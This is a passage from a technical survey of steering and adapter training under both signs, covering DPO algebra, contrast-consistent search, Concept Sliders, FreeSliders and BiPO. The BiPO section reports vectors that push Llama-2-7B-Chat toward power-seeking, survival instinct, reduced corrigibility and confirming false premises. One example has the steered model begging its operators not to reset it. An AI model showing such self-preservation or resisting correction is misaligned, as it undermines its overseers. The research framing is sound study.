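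$$\eta\,\big(\lVert g_+\rVert^2 - g_+\!\cdot g_-\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \eta\,\big(g_+\!\cdot g_- - \lVert g_-\rVert^2\big)$$

for $y_+$ and $y_-$. In the example these are $-3\eta$ and $-8\eta$. The margin grows by $5\eta$, as the loss demands, while both answers become less likely. Subtracting the same vector gives $+3\eta$ and $+8\eta$: the opposite answer gains more, again as the loss demands, and both become likelier. The sign flip therefore doesn't repair the problem, because small effects are almost entirely odd.

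When Yuan and colleagues trained models on summaries of forum posts, the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected summaries rose together in some runs and fell together in others, while the margin grew throughout. They also show, in a simplified setting, that the product $g_+ \cdot g_-$ gets larger as the two answers share more tokens. So in contrastive pairs, the close matching that helps shared content cancel also makes it harder to raise the likelihood of one answer while lowering that of the other.

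### Where the second sign matters

Two-sided DPO differs from one-sided DPO once $v$ has moved far enough for the margin to curve. Let $o$ and $e$ now be the odd and even parts of $\Delta$. Then $\Delta(v) = o + e$ and $-\Delta(-v) = o - e$. The function $\log\sigma$ is concave, meaning that its average over two points never exceeds its value at their midpoint, so

$$\log\sigma(\beta(o+e)) + \log\sigma(\beta(o-e)) \;\le\; 2\log\sigma(\beta o)$$

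The loss is the negative of the left side. For a given odd part, it is lowest when the even part is zero. Multiplying out the logarithms gives the total loss for the two signs as

$$\log\big[\,1 + 2\exp(-\beta o)\cosh(\beta e) + \exp(-2\beta o)\,\big]$$

The even part enters only through $\cosh$, which grows with $|e|$. One-sided training uses only $\exp(-\beta(o+e))$, so a positive even part lowers its loss as much as an equal odd part would.

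A small example makes the difference visible. Let the vector have two coordinates and let

$$\Delta(v) = 2v_1 + 3v_2^2$$

The first term reverses with the sign and the second does not. Fix $v_1 = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, and move $v_2$ from 0 to 0.5:

| $v_2$ | $\Delta(v)$ | $-\Delta(-v)$ | Loss, vector added | Loss, vector subtracted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
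| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.160 | 0.576 | 0.368 |

One-sided training would take the step because it nearly halves the loss with the vector added, but two-sided training would not, because the step raises the loss with the vector subtracted by a larger amount.

At exactly $v_2 = 0$, neither loss moves $v_2$, since the slope of $3v_2^2$ is zero there. But noise in the batches will usually push $v_2$ slightly away from zero. At $v_2 = 0.1$, one-sided training pushes it further out with a gradient of 0.158, while two-sided training pushes it back with a gradient of 0.0035, about 45 times weaker. By $v_2 = 0.5$ the two gradients are nearly equal in size, at 0.444 and 0.435. So adding the second sign immediately removes the pressure to grow an even effect, but it shrinks one strongly only once the effect is large.

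The value of $\beta$ weakens the penalty further. For a small even part, the average loss rises by about

$$\frac{\beta^2 e^2}{2}\,\sigma(\beta o)\,\sigma(-\beta o)$$

Wu and colleagues give $\beta = 0.1$ for BiPO. At this setting, starting from zero, an odd part of 1 lowers the loss by 0.049, while an even part of 1 raises the average loss by only 0.00125. Two-sided training therefore barely penalizes modest even effects. In one-sided training, an even part of 1 would lower the loss by the same 0.049 as an odd part.

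### How much of the response is even

This algebra matters only if real steering has an even part worth removing. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements that nearly answer this question. They applied seven combinations of intervention and training method, including LoRA adapters, trained vectors and plain differences of means, to Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. At each coefficient they computed the log-likelihood of a concept-positive answer minus that of a matched concept-negative one. This "preference" is $\Delta$ plus its starting value. They also computed "utility", the log-odds that the model produces either answer of the pair, as a proxy for coherent and relevant text.

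Preference changed roughly linearly with the coefficient near zero and then flattened, so its response was mostly odd for small coefficients. Utility peaked near zero and declined under both signs, which made its response mostly even.

This gives reason to doubt that a sign-flipped DPO loss will prevent garbled text. Xu and colleagues model each answer's probability as utility times preference, and utility cancels in the ratio of the two probabilities. If both answers become a thousand times less likely, $\Delta$ stays the same under either sign. The two-sided likelihood loss does reflect this damage, through $e_+ + e_-$. Xu and colleagues addressed it more directly by adding the likelihoods of both answers to a one-sided preference loss. With a steering vector on Gemma-2-9B, their combined score for concept, instruction-following and fluency on AxBench was 1.65 out of 2, against 1.56 for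 the best of the other methods. So a method can limit damage that affects both answers equally without training on a negative coefficient.

Their fitted curve also suggests where an even part of $\Delta$ could come from. It has the form

$$(a\,m + c)\,D(m) + b$$

where $m$ is the steering coefficient, $c$ reflects the model's own leaning before steering, and $D(m)$ falls from about 1 toward 0 as steering pushes the activations into unfamiliar territory. If $D$ falls equally fast in both directions, the odd part is $a\,m\,D(m)$ and the even part is $c\,(D(m) - 1)$. For a model that leans against the target behavior, $c$ is negative and the even part is positive. With $c = -4$ and $D = 0.5$, it is $+2$. Strong steering in *any* direction would erode the model's reluctance, and one-sided training could profit from that without finding the behavior at all. The curve fits very well, with $R^2$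 above 0.95 in most settings, but it has nine adjustable numbers, so the good fit is only modest support for this mechanism.

Other work suggests that the even part is small at ordinary strengths. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025), steering shifts the log-odds of a behavior in proportion to the coefficient. The paper's model, which combines this shift with the effect of examples in the prompt, predicted Llama-3.1-8B's held-out answer probabilities with a correlation of 0.98 across five personas. The vectors came from plain subtraction, so a nearly odd response evidently does not require sign-flipped training. A trained vector might still behave differently, since an optimizer can search thousands of dimensions for curvature that lowers the loss.

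Theory also suggests nearly straight lines for one-word answers. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analyzed a simplified model whose token scores are a linear function of the steered activation. They proved that the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls as the coefficient grows. But the log-ratio of any two tokens' probabilities is exactly linear in the coefficient, because both probabilities share the same normalizing sum, which cancels. Whole answers leave more room for even effects because, once $y_+$ and $y_-$ differ by a word, the model computes later tokens from different contexts and the normalizing sums no longer match.

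Adding and subtracting a vector sometimes have effects of very different sizes. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a vector that influences which of two tasks a model chooses. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the vector from one task's tokens controlled the choice completely at high coefficients, while adding it gave only a small boost. To illustrate with invented numbers, if adding the vector raised the probability of choosing a task from 0.5 to 0.6 and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0, the odd part of the change would be 0.3 and the even part −0.2.

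Interventions on weights should have more even effects than a single vector. The algebra above doesn't depend on whether $v$ changes activations or weights, and Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, derive conditions under which small versions of the two have matching effects. Their match holds only to first order, however, and even effects begin at second order. Suppose an adapter changes two successive matrices by $\alpha M_1$ and $\alpha M_2$. The output is then

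$$(W_2 + \alpha M_2)(W_1 + \alpha M_1)\,x$$

which contains the term $\alpha^2 M_2 M_1 x$. That term is the same for $+\alpha$ and $-\alpha$, even though nothing in the formula is curved except the product of the two changes. Adapters that span many layers have many such terms, so sign-flipped training has more to remove there.

### What survives both signs

None of these losses removes a confound that correlates with the pole, such as length when the honest answers are always longer. The confound is part of $g_+ - g_-$ from the first step and part of the odd component of $\Delta$ later on, because subtracting the vector shortens the answers, which favors the shorter, dishonest one. Balancing length across the pairs would help, as balancing the answer letters did.

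Behaviors without an opposite cause a different problem. For "mentions apple trees", the other pole is an ordinary answer that doesn't mention them. Suppose a vector raises the margin by 4 when added and does nothing when subtracted, which is reasonable for such a concept. Then $o = 2$ and $e = 2$, and the loss treats half of a legitimate effect as something to remove. With $\beta = 1$, the two signs have losses of 0.018 and 0.693. Almost all the remaining improvement is on the negative side, where training can lower the loss by making an answer the model would hardly ever give even less likely. Training can also pick up an unrelated direction that happens to do this, as French and dogs shared one dimension in the superposition example. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem for steering vectors by deleting the direction from the activations instead of subtracting it.

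In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, subtracting a difference-of-means vector ever more strongly concentrates the probability on the tokens that the negative examples favored most, relative to the positive ones. These will be tokens of an opposite concept if the negative examples show one, but if the negative examples are random texts, they will be whatever tokens those texts happened to contain more often than the positive examples did.

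### Other losses that contrast two cases

Other methods use pairs in a way that resembles sign-flipped training. The closest is *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), from Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It reads a model's activations and doesn't steer them. The aim is to find out which statements a model represents as true without giving the method any labels. Each yes-or-no question becomes two statements, $x_+$ with the answer "Yes" and $x_-$ with the answer "No". A linear probe assigns each one a probability of being true, and training minimizes

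$$\big[\,p(x_+) + p(x_-) - 1\,\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_+),\, p(x_-)\}^2$$

The first term, for consistency, is lowest when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, for confidence, rules out the trivial solution in which both are 0.5. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels.

Before training, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from the activation of every "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No". This removes the difference of means, which CAA would keep because it groups answers by behavior, so the difference contains the behavior. CCS instead groups them by the word "Yes" or "No". In balanced data, about half the statements in each group are true, so the difference of means contains the difference between the two words and little information about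 truth.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that even after the Yes/No difference is removed, the most prominent remaining difference may not be the model's knowledge. CCS relies on truth being the most prominent difference.

The consistency term requires oddness. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, show that a linear probe on centered activations satisfies this term when it gives the two statements equal and opposite scores. They then trained probes on Llama-2-7B with each term alone, using five datasets on which full CCS scored between 87% and 100%. Average accuracy was between 60% and 70% with only the consistency term, and between 81% and 100% with only the confidence term.

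Consistency alone does so badly because it is easy to satisfy. If the activations barely vary along some direction, both scores are near zero and so is their sum, whatever the direction represents. Schouten and Bloem conclude that the sum should be small *relative* to the size of the scores. With steering vectors too, a tiny even part means little if the odd part is also tiny. Two-sided DPO partly protects against this because it rewards a large odd part as well as penalizing an even one.

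*Representation Engineering* (2023) uses contrast to set a target for an adapter. For each question, a frozen copy of the model reads the question with a neutral prompt, a prompt for the target pole and a prompt for the opposite pole. Call the resulting activations $r$, $r_+$ and $r_-$. Training adjusts a LoRA so that its activation on the *neutral* prompt, $r_{\text{LoRA}}$, approaches a shifted version of the original, by minimizing

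$$\big\lVert\, r_{\text{LoRA}} - \big[\,r + \alpha\,(r_+ - r_-)\,\big] \big\rVert$$

with the option of adding a fixed steering vector to the target. Whatever the two prompts have in common cancels in $r_+ - r_-$, separately for each question and token. The loss also covers every coordinate of the activation, so any other change in the targeted layers costs something, which is not true of DPO. But all the differences between the two prompts remain in the target, and training never runs the adapter with a negative coefficient, so nothing in the loss determines what subtracting it would do.

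The same work also has a recipe that applies PCA to pair differences, where it flips signs only so that PCA can find the direction. Centering the data removes a difference $d$ that is identical in every pair, so PCA misses it. Reversing every second difference gives $+d, -d, +d, -d$, which varies only along $d$. This doesn't remove any confounds from $d$.

In much of machine learning, "contrastive" means nearly the reverse. InfoNCE, a common loss for learning representations of images and text, brings two views of the same item together and pushes different items apart. *GramStatTexNet* (2026) gives a linear version for photographs of textures. It looks for a projection $P$ that minimizes

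$$\sum \big\lVert P a(x_j) - P a(x_k) \big\rVert^2$$

over pairs of crops from the same photograph, where $a(x)$ holds the statistics of a crop. A second condition fixes the overall variance of the output, so that $P$ cannot simply shrink everything to zero. This discards what differs within a pair and keeps what the two crops share. Applied to an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question, it would keep the topic and throw away the honesty.

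In the comparison below, "reverses" means that an effect changes sign when the coefficient does.

| Objective | What cancels | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, one sign | Nothing | Everything that makes the target answer likelier, including shared content |
| Likelihood, both signs | Equal effects on both answers, if they reverse | Differences between the poles that reverse; equal effects on both answers that do not reverse |
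| DPO, one sign | Equal effects on both answers | All differences between the poles, including effects on the margin that do not reverse |
| DPO, both signs | Equal effects on both answers; training also discourages effects on the margin that do not reverse | Differences that reverse, including confounds such as length |
| Contrast-consistent search | The average Yes/No difference; scores that are equal for both statements | The most prominent remaining contrast, which may not be truth |
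| Adapter trained toward a contrast vector | Whatever the two prompts have in common | Every difference between the prompts; the effect of a negative coefficient stays untrained |
| InfoNCE | Differences between two views of one item | Whatever the two views share and other items lack |

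## Concept Sliders: one image adapter trained at plus and minus

*Concept Sliders* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) is an early use of sign-flipped training in image generation. It trains small LoRA adapters that let a user increase or decrease one attribute of a generated picture, such as a person's age, by changing a coefficient. The paper describes sliders learned from pairs of images and sliders learned from pairs of prompts. Only the image sliders are trained with both positive and negative coefficients, but most of the published measurements are of the prompt sliders.

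Both kinds run on *diffusion models*, which make images by removing noise. During training, a program mixes random noise into a picture, and the model predicts that noise from the noisy picture, the noise level and a text prompt. The loss is the squared error of the prediction. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes part of it.

### One adapter, two images

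Suppose an artist has pairs of portraits that differ only in that picture A has small eyes and picture B has large ones. On their project page, Gandikota and colleagues mention sliders made from just six to eight pairs. At each training step a program adds the same noise $\epsilon$ to both pictures, giving $x_A$ and $x_B$, and training minimizes

$$\lVert \epsilon_-(x_A) - \epsilon \rVert^2 + \lVert \epsilon_+(x_B) - \epsilon \rVert^2$$

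Here $\epsilon_-$ and $\epsilon_+$ are the model's predictions with the adapter subtracted and added, respectively. The first term falls when subtracting the adapter improves the model's denoising of small-eyed portraits, and the second falls when adding it improves the denoising of large-eyed ones. Neither term contains a rejected image, so any cancellation must come from the change of sign, as in the two-sided likelihood loss.

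Because the error is squared, one can work out what cancels, assuming that the adapter shifts the prediction in the same way for both pictures. Call the shift $o + e$ when the adapter is added and $-o + e$ when it is subtracted, where $o$ is the odd part and $e$ the even part. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the original model's errors on the two pictures. The loss then equals

$$2\left\lVert \frac{r_A + r_B}{2} + e \right\rVert^2 + 2\left\lVert \frac{r_B - r_A}{2} + o \right\rVert^2$$

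The odd part depends only on the difference between the two errors, and the even part only on their average. If the error at some point in the picture is 0.3 on A and 0.5 on B, an adapter trained on B alone would learn a shift of −0.5, most of it unrelated to eyes. An adapter trained under both signs would learn an odd shift of −0.1 and, if it can produce one, an even shift of −0.4.

So the loss keeps shared content out of the odd part but allows it in the even part. If all the portraits have the same pencil texture, adding that texture under both signs lowers the loss. A purely linear change could not add it under both signs, but a LoRA that changes many successive layers can.

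Training at two settings also leaves the settings between them unconstrained. *SliderEdit++* (Zarei, Nag and colleagues, 2026) found that image-editing sliders often jump because the model's response to the coefficient is not linear. For example, a person's hair may suddenly change color partway along. Part of the paper's remedy is a penalty on the difference between the prediction at the midpoint of two coefficients and the average of the predictions at those coefficients. For $+\alpha$ and $-\alpha$, whose midpoint is zero, that difference would be exactly the even part, but the paper did not test this because it only used coefficients from 0 to 1.

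### The text slider subtracts before training

A text slider needs three prompts, such as "person", "old person" and "young person". Call them $c$, $c_+$ and $c_-$. The frozen model predicts the noise for each one, and the adapter learns to turn the prediction for the neutral prompt into

$$\epsilon(x, c) + \eta\,\big[\,\epsilon(x, c_+) - \epsilon(x, c_-)\,\big]$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. Anything the model predicts equally for "old person" and "young person", such as the presence of a face, cancels in the bracket before training starts. The adapter trained toward a contrast vector in *Representation Engineering* works in the same way. The formula has no negative coefficient for the adapter.

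The target comes from Bayes' rule. Gandikota and colleagues want to multiply the probability of each image $X$ by

$$\left(\frac{P(c_+ \mid X)}{P(c_- \mid X)}\right)^{\eta}$$

so that images become likelier the older the person in them looks. Bayes' rule turns this ratio into $P(X \mid c_+)/P(X \mid c_-)$ times a constant, because the overall probability $P(X)$ appears in both halves and cancels. A diffusion model's noise prediction is proportional to the gradient of a log-probability, and taking the logarithm turns the ratio into a difference.

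Subtracting a finished text slider often works even though it was never subtracted during training. The slider can evidently reverse well if its concept has an opposite. Gandikota and colleagues tested 15 text sliders at 12 settings each, using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. Sliders for concepts with a natural antonym, such as expensive and cheap, changed the score about equally in both directions, while those for concepts without one, such as wearing glasses, soon reached a limit on the negative side.

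### Preservation concepts

Gandikota and colleagues found that a single pair of prompts sometimes gave an entangled direction. For example, their age slider also changed people's race or gender. If the model draws more men for "old person" than for "young person", the difference between the two predictions includes gender, and reversing the sign will not remove it.

They therefore added *preservation concepts*, which are attributes that the slider should leave alone. Both prompts name the attribute $p$, and the target adds up the differences over a list of them:

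$$\epsilon(x, c) + \eta \sum_{p} \big[\,\epsilon(x, (c_+, p)) - \epsilon(x, (c_-, p))\,\big]$$

One pair might be "Asian old person" and "Asian young person", with similar pairs for other races. Race is then the same on both sides of every pair and largely cancels. The same matching makes contrastive pairs useful, and in both cases it protects only the attributes that someone thought to name. Gandikota and colleagues say that an automatic way of choosing these attributes would be preferable. The formula sums the differences instead of averaging them, so adding pairs makes the shift larger unless the user lowers $\eta$.

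### What the measurements found

Gandikota and colleagues evaluated the text sliders with two metrics. The change in CLIP score for a caption describing the edit measures the edit's strength, and LPIPS, a perceptual distance from the original image, measures how much the picture changed. The paper compares the sliders with Prompt-to-Prompt, which adds a word to the prompt and reuses the original image's attention patterns. The sliders produced stronger edits with a lower LPIPS for age, hair and sky. The fairest comparison is the edit that makes cars rusty, because both methods changed the CLIP score by almost the same amount (7.60 for the slider and 7.67 for Prompt-to-Prompt). LPIPS was 0.09 for the slider and 0.25 for Prompt-to-Prompt.

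Some of this advantage comes from keeping the sliders off during the first denoising steps, which fix the layout of the picture. In a separate test, Gandikota and colleagues found that keeping a slider off for longer lowered both the LPIPS distance and the strength of the edit, so a low LPIPS alone is not evidence of a clean direction.

Concept Sliders also counted how often an age edit changed the person's apparent race or gender. The table includes a second baseline, prompt composition, which adds the prediction for "old person" during generation without training anything.

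| Method for editing age | Change in CLIP score | LPIPS | Share of images with changed race or gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text slider | 3.93 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Without preservation concepts | 3.39 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Without the low-rank constraint | 3.18 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 1.10 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Prompt composition | 3.14 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

Without preservation concepts, the trained slider changed race or gender about as often as untrained prompt composition did. Naming the protected attributes therefore seems to account for most of the improvement, and the low-rank constraint for some of it. These results cover only one attribute, and the size of the effect may depend on the setup. *Text Slider* (Chiu, Fang and Chen, 2025) measured a Concept Slider for age on the same image model and reported a CLIP change of only 2.01, with an LPIPS of 0.05.

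Interference was still a problem in practice. *VIBE* (2026) describes an image editor trained partly on image pairs made with Concept Sliders. Its developers screened these pairs with age and gender estimators. They required gender to stay the same and, for sliders not meant to change age, allowed an age shift of at most three years.

The only quantitative test of a visual slider was for eye size. The slider increased average eye area by 175%, close to the 184% difference within the training pairs, with an LPIPS of 0.06 (lower means less change to the image). Two methods that teach a model a new concept from example images did worse. Custom Diffusion increased eye area by 97% with an LPIPS of 0.23, and Textual Inversion by 81% with an LPIPS of 0.21. Custom Diffusion also tended to give people blond hair, and Textual Inversion blue eyes, because both traits were common among the large-eyed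 faces in the training set. The visual slider was trained on each face with both eye sizes, so hair and eye color were the same on both sides of a pair.

### No ablation removes the sign flip

The eye-size result is consistent with the idea that training under both signs cancels shared content, but it does not isolate the sign flip's effect. Custom Diffusion and Textual Inversion train different parts of the model and do not use the paired small-eyed images. The slider's advantage could therefore come from the paired data, the low-rank adapter, the late start during generation or the sign flip. Gandikota and colleagues ran both of their ablations on the text slider for age, whose formula has no sign flip to remove.

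A direct test would train three visual sliders on the same pairs. The first would learn only from the large-eyed pictures, with the adapter always added. The second would be the difference between two adapters, each trained on one of the two sets of pictures. The third would use the Concept Sliders method, which trains one adapter at both plus and minus. Gandikota and colleagues mention an earlier recipe that merges two overfitted LoRAs to capture an edit, much like the second slider, but they don't compare their method with it.

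### FreeSliders: the same subtraction without training

Ezra, Zisling and colleagues (2025), in *FreeSliders*, dropped the adapter altogether. After a few ordinary denoising steps, their method runs the frozen model on the neutral, positive and negative prompts at every step and adds the difference directly:

$$\epsilon(x, c) + \mu\,\big[\,\epsilon(x, c_+) - \epsilon(x, c_-)\,\big]$$

This is the text slider's target, now computed during generation instead of used to train an adapter. For a given noisy image, changing the sign of $\mu$ exactly reverses the added term. The finished pictures need not be exact opposites, because each step changes the input to the next.

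Ezra and colleagues compared FreeSliders with Concept Sliders on ten concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 100 random starting points per concept and seven slider settings. FreeSliders covered a slightly wider range of each concept (2.85 compared with 2.54 in CLIP units) and had a lower average LPIPS distance (0.018 compared with 0.062). Concept Sliders were very slightly smoother. Each Concept Slider took 22 minutes to train. FreeSliders need no training, but generation takes 9.5 seconds instead of 6.5.

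Because FreeSliders had the wider range, it is unlikely to have preserved more of the picture simply by making weaker edits. But LPIPS does not show which attributes changed, and Ezra and colleagues did not count changes of race or gender. Their Concept Sliders baseline was also a text slider with a single pair of opposite prompts, so it had neither preservation concepts nor a sign flip. The comparison shows that this kind of subtraction does not require training an adapter, but it provides no evidence about the visual slider.

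### CASL: one feature from a sparse autoencoder

*CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) instead trained an SAE on the middle layer of a diffusion model, then used captions such as "face" and "smiling face" to learn which SAE features produce a given edit. The main test steered with only the top-ranked feature for each concept.

Their measure of interference is the *editing precision ratio*. A classifier scores each face for the target attribute and for the other labeled attributes in CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs. The ratio divides the average change in the target score by the average change in the others, so higher is cleaner. He and colleagues edited 32 images per attribute and repeated the scoring with several classifiers, two of which appear here:

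| Attribute | Concept Slider, ResNet18 | CASL, ResNet18 | Concept Slider, ViT-B/16 | CASL, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.95 | 4.47 | 1.64 | 2.37 |
| Big nose | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.27 | 1.57 |
| Young | 0.94 | 1.82 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Beards | 0.92 | 2.16 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| Blond hair | 0.76 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 1.06 |

CASL is clearly ahead for smiling and blond hair, but its lead for beards almost disappears with the second classifier, and the order reverses for youth. He et al. advise comparing these ratios only within one classifier. The slider did better for youth on a separate measure of whether the face still looks like the same person, scoring 0.65 compared with 0.39.

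The setup also put the sliders at a disadvantage. The sliders that He and colleagues trained used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a general image model, while CASL used a model trained on faces. The sliders again had one prompt pair per concept and no preservation concepts. They ran at strengths of up to 128, whereas the original evaluation used −3 to 3, according to Ezra and colleagues. Pushing any adapter that far is likely to change much more than the target.

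### Both signs, plus explicit targets for everything else

*Measured Sliders* (Chen, Wei and Yin, 2026) brings back training under both signs and adds a direct penalty for off-target effects. It defines attributes such as brightness, contrast and warmth by formulas computed from the image. Each training step picks one attribute's adapter, a random sign and a random strength. The loss trains the adapter to change that attribute's measurement in proportion to the signed strength and leave all the other measurements unchanged.

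Chen and colleagues scored the sliders by dividing the change in the target measurement by the largest change in any other measurement, after scaling each by how much it naturally varies between images. Across five attributes, this ratio averaged 2.59 for their sliders, 1.50 for FreeSliders and 0.76 for Concept Sliders. Their sliders were trained on the same measurements used in the test, so their lead is unsurprising.

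The ablation is more informative about sign flips. Removing the requirement that other measurements stay constant, while keeping the random signs, more than doubled the largest off-target change at a similar effect on the target. Contrast that rises and falls with brightness is, like answer length, a confound that training under both signs does not remove.

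## BiPO: a steering vector trained on preferences in both directions

Cao and colleagues introduced bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO) in 2024. It trains a steering vector for a language model under both positive and negative signs. They also trained vectors without the negative sign, a test missing from Concept Sliders, and these vectors covered a narrower range of behavior. Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a similar comparison on Gemini 1.5 and found almost no difference.

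### The trouble with appended letters

Cao and colleagues tested CAA's assumption that an appended answer letter puts the model in the state of having chosen that answer. They let Llama-2-7B-Chat continue writing after the letter, with the CAA vector added. In their example, someone has found buried gold and proposes either (A) claiming it in secret or (B) telling the authorities. They appended A, the wealth-seeking answer, and the model then advised against it.

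Cao and colleagues say such mismatches are frequent, especially when the chosen option is unethical, but they give no rate for the persona questions. Panickssery and colleagues had found that the same model typically justified whichever letter it was given. Both findings could be right if the mismatches occur mostly with unethical options. In those cases, the subtraction may partly compare a letter the model is about to reject with one it is about to justify, which is not the intended contrast.

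BiPO replaces the letters with complete written answers and measures how likely the steered model is to produce them. This brings training closer to actual use, but the answers still come from a dataset, and the model writes nothing during training. BiPO therefore assumes that if a vector makes a prewritten answer more likely, it will also change what the model writes by itself.

### The algorithm, step by step

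Each training example has a question, an answer that shows the target behavior and an answer that shows its opposite. For power-seeking there are 642 of them. Training then goes as follows:

1. Set the vector $v$ to zero. For Llama-2-7B-Chat it has 4,096 entries, and these are the only numbers that training changes.
2. Draw a batch of four examples.
3. Draw a sign $d$ from $\{-1, +1\}$ with equal probability, once for the whole batch.
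4. Compute the likelihood of both answers under the frozen model, first without the vector and then with $dv$ added to every token's activation at layer 15.
5. Compute the margin $\Delta(dv)$, which is the gain of the target answer minus the gain of the opposite one.
6. Compute the loss below, average it over the batch, and let the optimizer AdamW update $v$.
7. Return to step 2.

The loss for one example is

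$$-\log \sigma\big(d\,\beta\,\Delta(dv)\big)$$

with $\beta = 0.1$. The sign appears twice. Inside $\Delta$ it decides whether the program adds or subtracts the vector, and in front of $\beta$ it decides which answer should win. Suppose $d = -1$, and subtracting the vector lowers the log-likelihood of the power-seeking answer by 4 and raises that of the other by 2. Then $\Delta(-v) = -6$, the scaled margin is $+0.6$, and the loss is 0.44. If subtracting the vector had raised both answers by 2, the margin would be zero and the loss would stay at its starting value of 0.69.

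Cao and colleagues trained for 20 passes through the persona data. For power-seeking, that was about 3,210 updates, roughly half under each sign. Training a wealth-seeking vector took about 17 minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so it doesn't fix the vector's length. A multiplier of 1 applies the vector at whatever length it had when training ended, and two vectors at the same multiplier may differ in strength because one is longer. This complicates most of the comparisons that follow.

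### Personas, truthfulness and hallucination

The persona tests cover power-seeking, wealth-seeking, survival instinct and a form of corrigibility (willingness to accept new goals that make the model less helpful, harmless and honest). Llama-2-7B-Chat answered held-out open-ended questions, 82 for corrigibility and 200 for each of the others, at multipliers from −2 to 2. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 4 for the behavior being tested. One question was whether the model would want to become President of the United States. The answer at +2 was yes and mentioned leaving a legacy, while the answer at −2 was no, with a warning about the pressure of the job.

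BiPO covered a wider range of scores on all four personas than either CAA or Freeform, a variant of CAA that takes its pairs from free text. The same was true on Mistral-7B. On Llama all three methods used layer 15, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the difference. The lengths of the vectors might explain some of it, since Cao and colleagues used equal multipliers without making the vectors equally long. BiPO also trained on the kind of answer the test called for, while CAA used only answer letters.

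The scoring rules allow some confounds. An answer that accepts more power gets a 3 if it mentions ethical limits and a 4 if it ignores them, so a vector that only removed ethical caveats would raise the power-seeking score. With the survival-instinct vector at +2, the model wrote that it was crying and sobbing and begged its operators not to reset it. Under GPT-4's scale, this is a strong survival instinct, but the scale does not measure the melodrama that the vector also added.

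For truthfulness, Cao and colleagues trained on 327 TruthfulQA questions and tested on another 409. One of their two measures, MC1, is how often the model gives the single correct option the highest probability. BiPO raised MC1 by about 15 percentage points, while CAA raised it by about 3. But both sets of questions come from the same benchmark, so a vector that had captured only the benchmark's surface cues, such as negation, would also do well on the test questions.

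The hallucination questions often have a false premise. One asks whether NATO is a multinational rock band with members from 30 countries. With the vector added, the model confirmed this and praised the band's music. With the vector subtracted, it corrected the mistake. The average score was 1.37 without steering, 2.64 at +1 and 1.17 at −1. Adding the vector therefore had a large effect and subtracting it a small one, though the unsteered model was already close to the minimum of 1. In questions like the NATO one, making things up also means agreeing with the user, so the vector may well contain some of both behaviors.

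### Side effects: MMLU, sums of vectors and a larger trial

Cao and colleagues tested whether steering harmed the models' general knowledge, using 1,710 MMLU questions, 30 from each of its 57 subjects. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 45.9% correctly without steering and between 45.4% and 46.0% with the four persona vectors at +1 or −1. Mistral's accuracy changed by at most 1.2 percentage points. At those strengths, the persona vectors evidently did little harm to multiple-choice knowledge. Cao and colleagues did not run this test at ±2, where the widest persona effects occurred, or with the truthfulness and hallucination vectors.

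A more revealing test appears in the paper under another name. To show that vectors can work together, Cao and colleagues added two at once and scored both behaviors:

| Behavior scored | No steering | Its own vector at +1 | Second vector | Both at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.67 | 2.38 | Wealth-seeking | 2.67 |
| Wealth-seeking | 1.46 | 1.89 | Power-seeking | 2.30 |
| Corrigibility | 1.50 | 1.62 | Hallucination | 1.94 |
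| Hallucination | 1.37 | 2.64 | Corrigibility | 3.24 |

They call this synergy, but it is also evidence of off-target effects. If each vector moved only its own behavior, the last column would match the third. Some overlap between power and wealth is natural, but the overlap between corrigibility and hallucination is more surprising. The corrigibility vector raised its own score by only 0.12, yet it added 0.60 to the hallucination score when the hallucination vector was already active. The two vectors may overlap because both datasets often reward agreeing to whatever the user has proposed. Or the second vector may have disturbed a model that was already unstable. Distinguishing these explanations would require the hallucination score with the corrigibility vector alone, which the paper doesn't report.

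Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used BiPO to adjust an AI's warmth by degrees, then studied its effects on 3,534 people in two randomized trials. They trained 32 vectors on about 15,900 preference pairs and chose one for Llama-3.1-70B that combined strong steering with coherent text. In a calibration study, 297 people rated conversations at multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. Ratings of how relationship-seeking the model was rose linearly with the multiplier, while coherence had no significant linear trend.

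The vector also gave finer control than a prompt. An automated grader scored the text from 1 to 10, and each unit increase in the multiplier raised the score by 2.39 points. Equivalent steps in a written persona instruction raised it by 1.83 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 for GPT-4o. When a simulated user asked the model to change its manner halfway through, the score moved by less than 0.25 with the vector and by 3.9 to 4.5 with a prompt.

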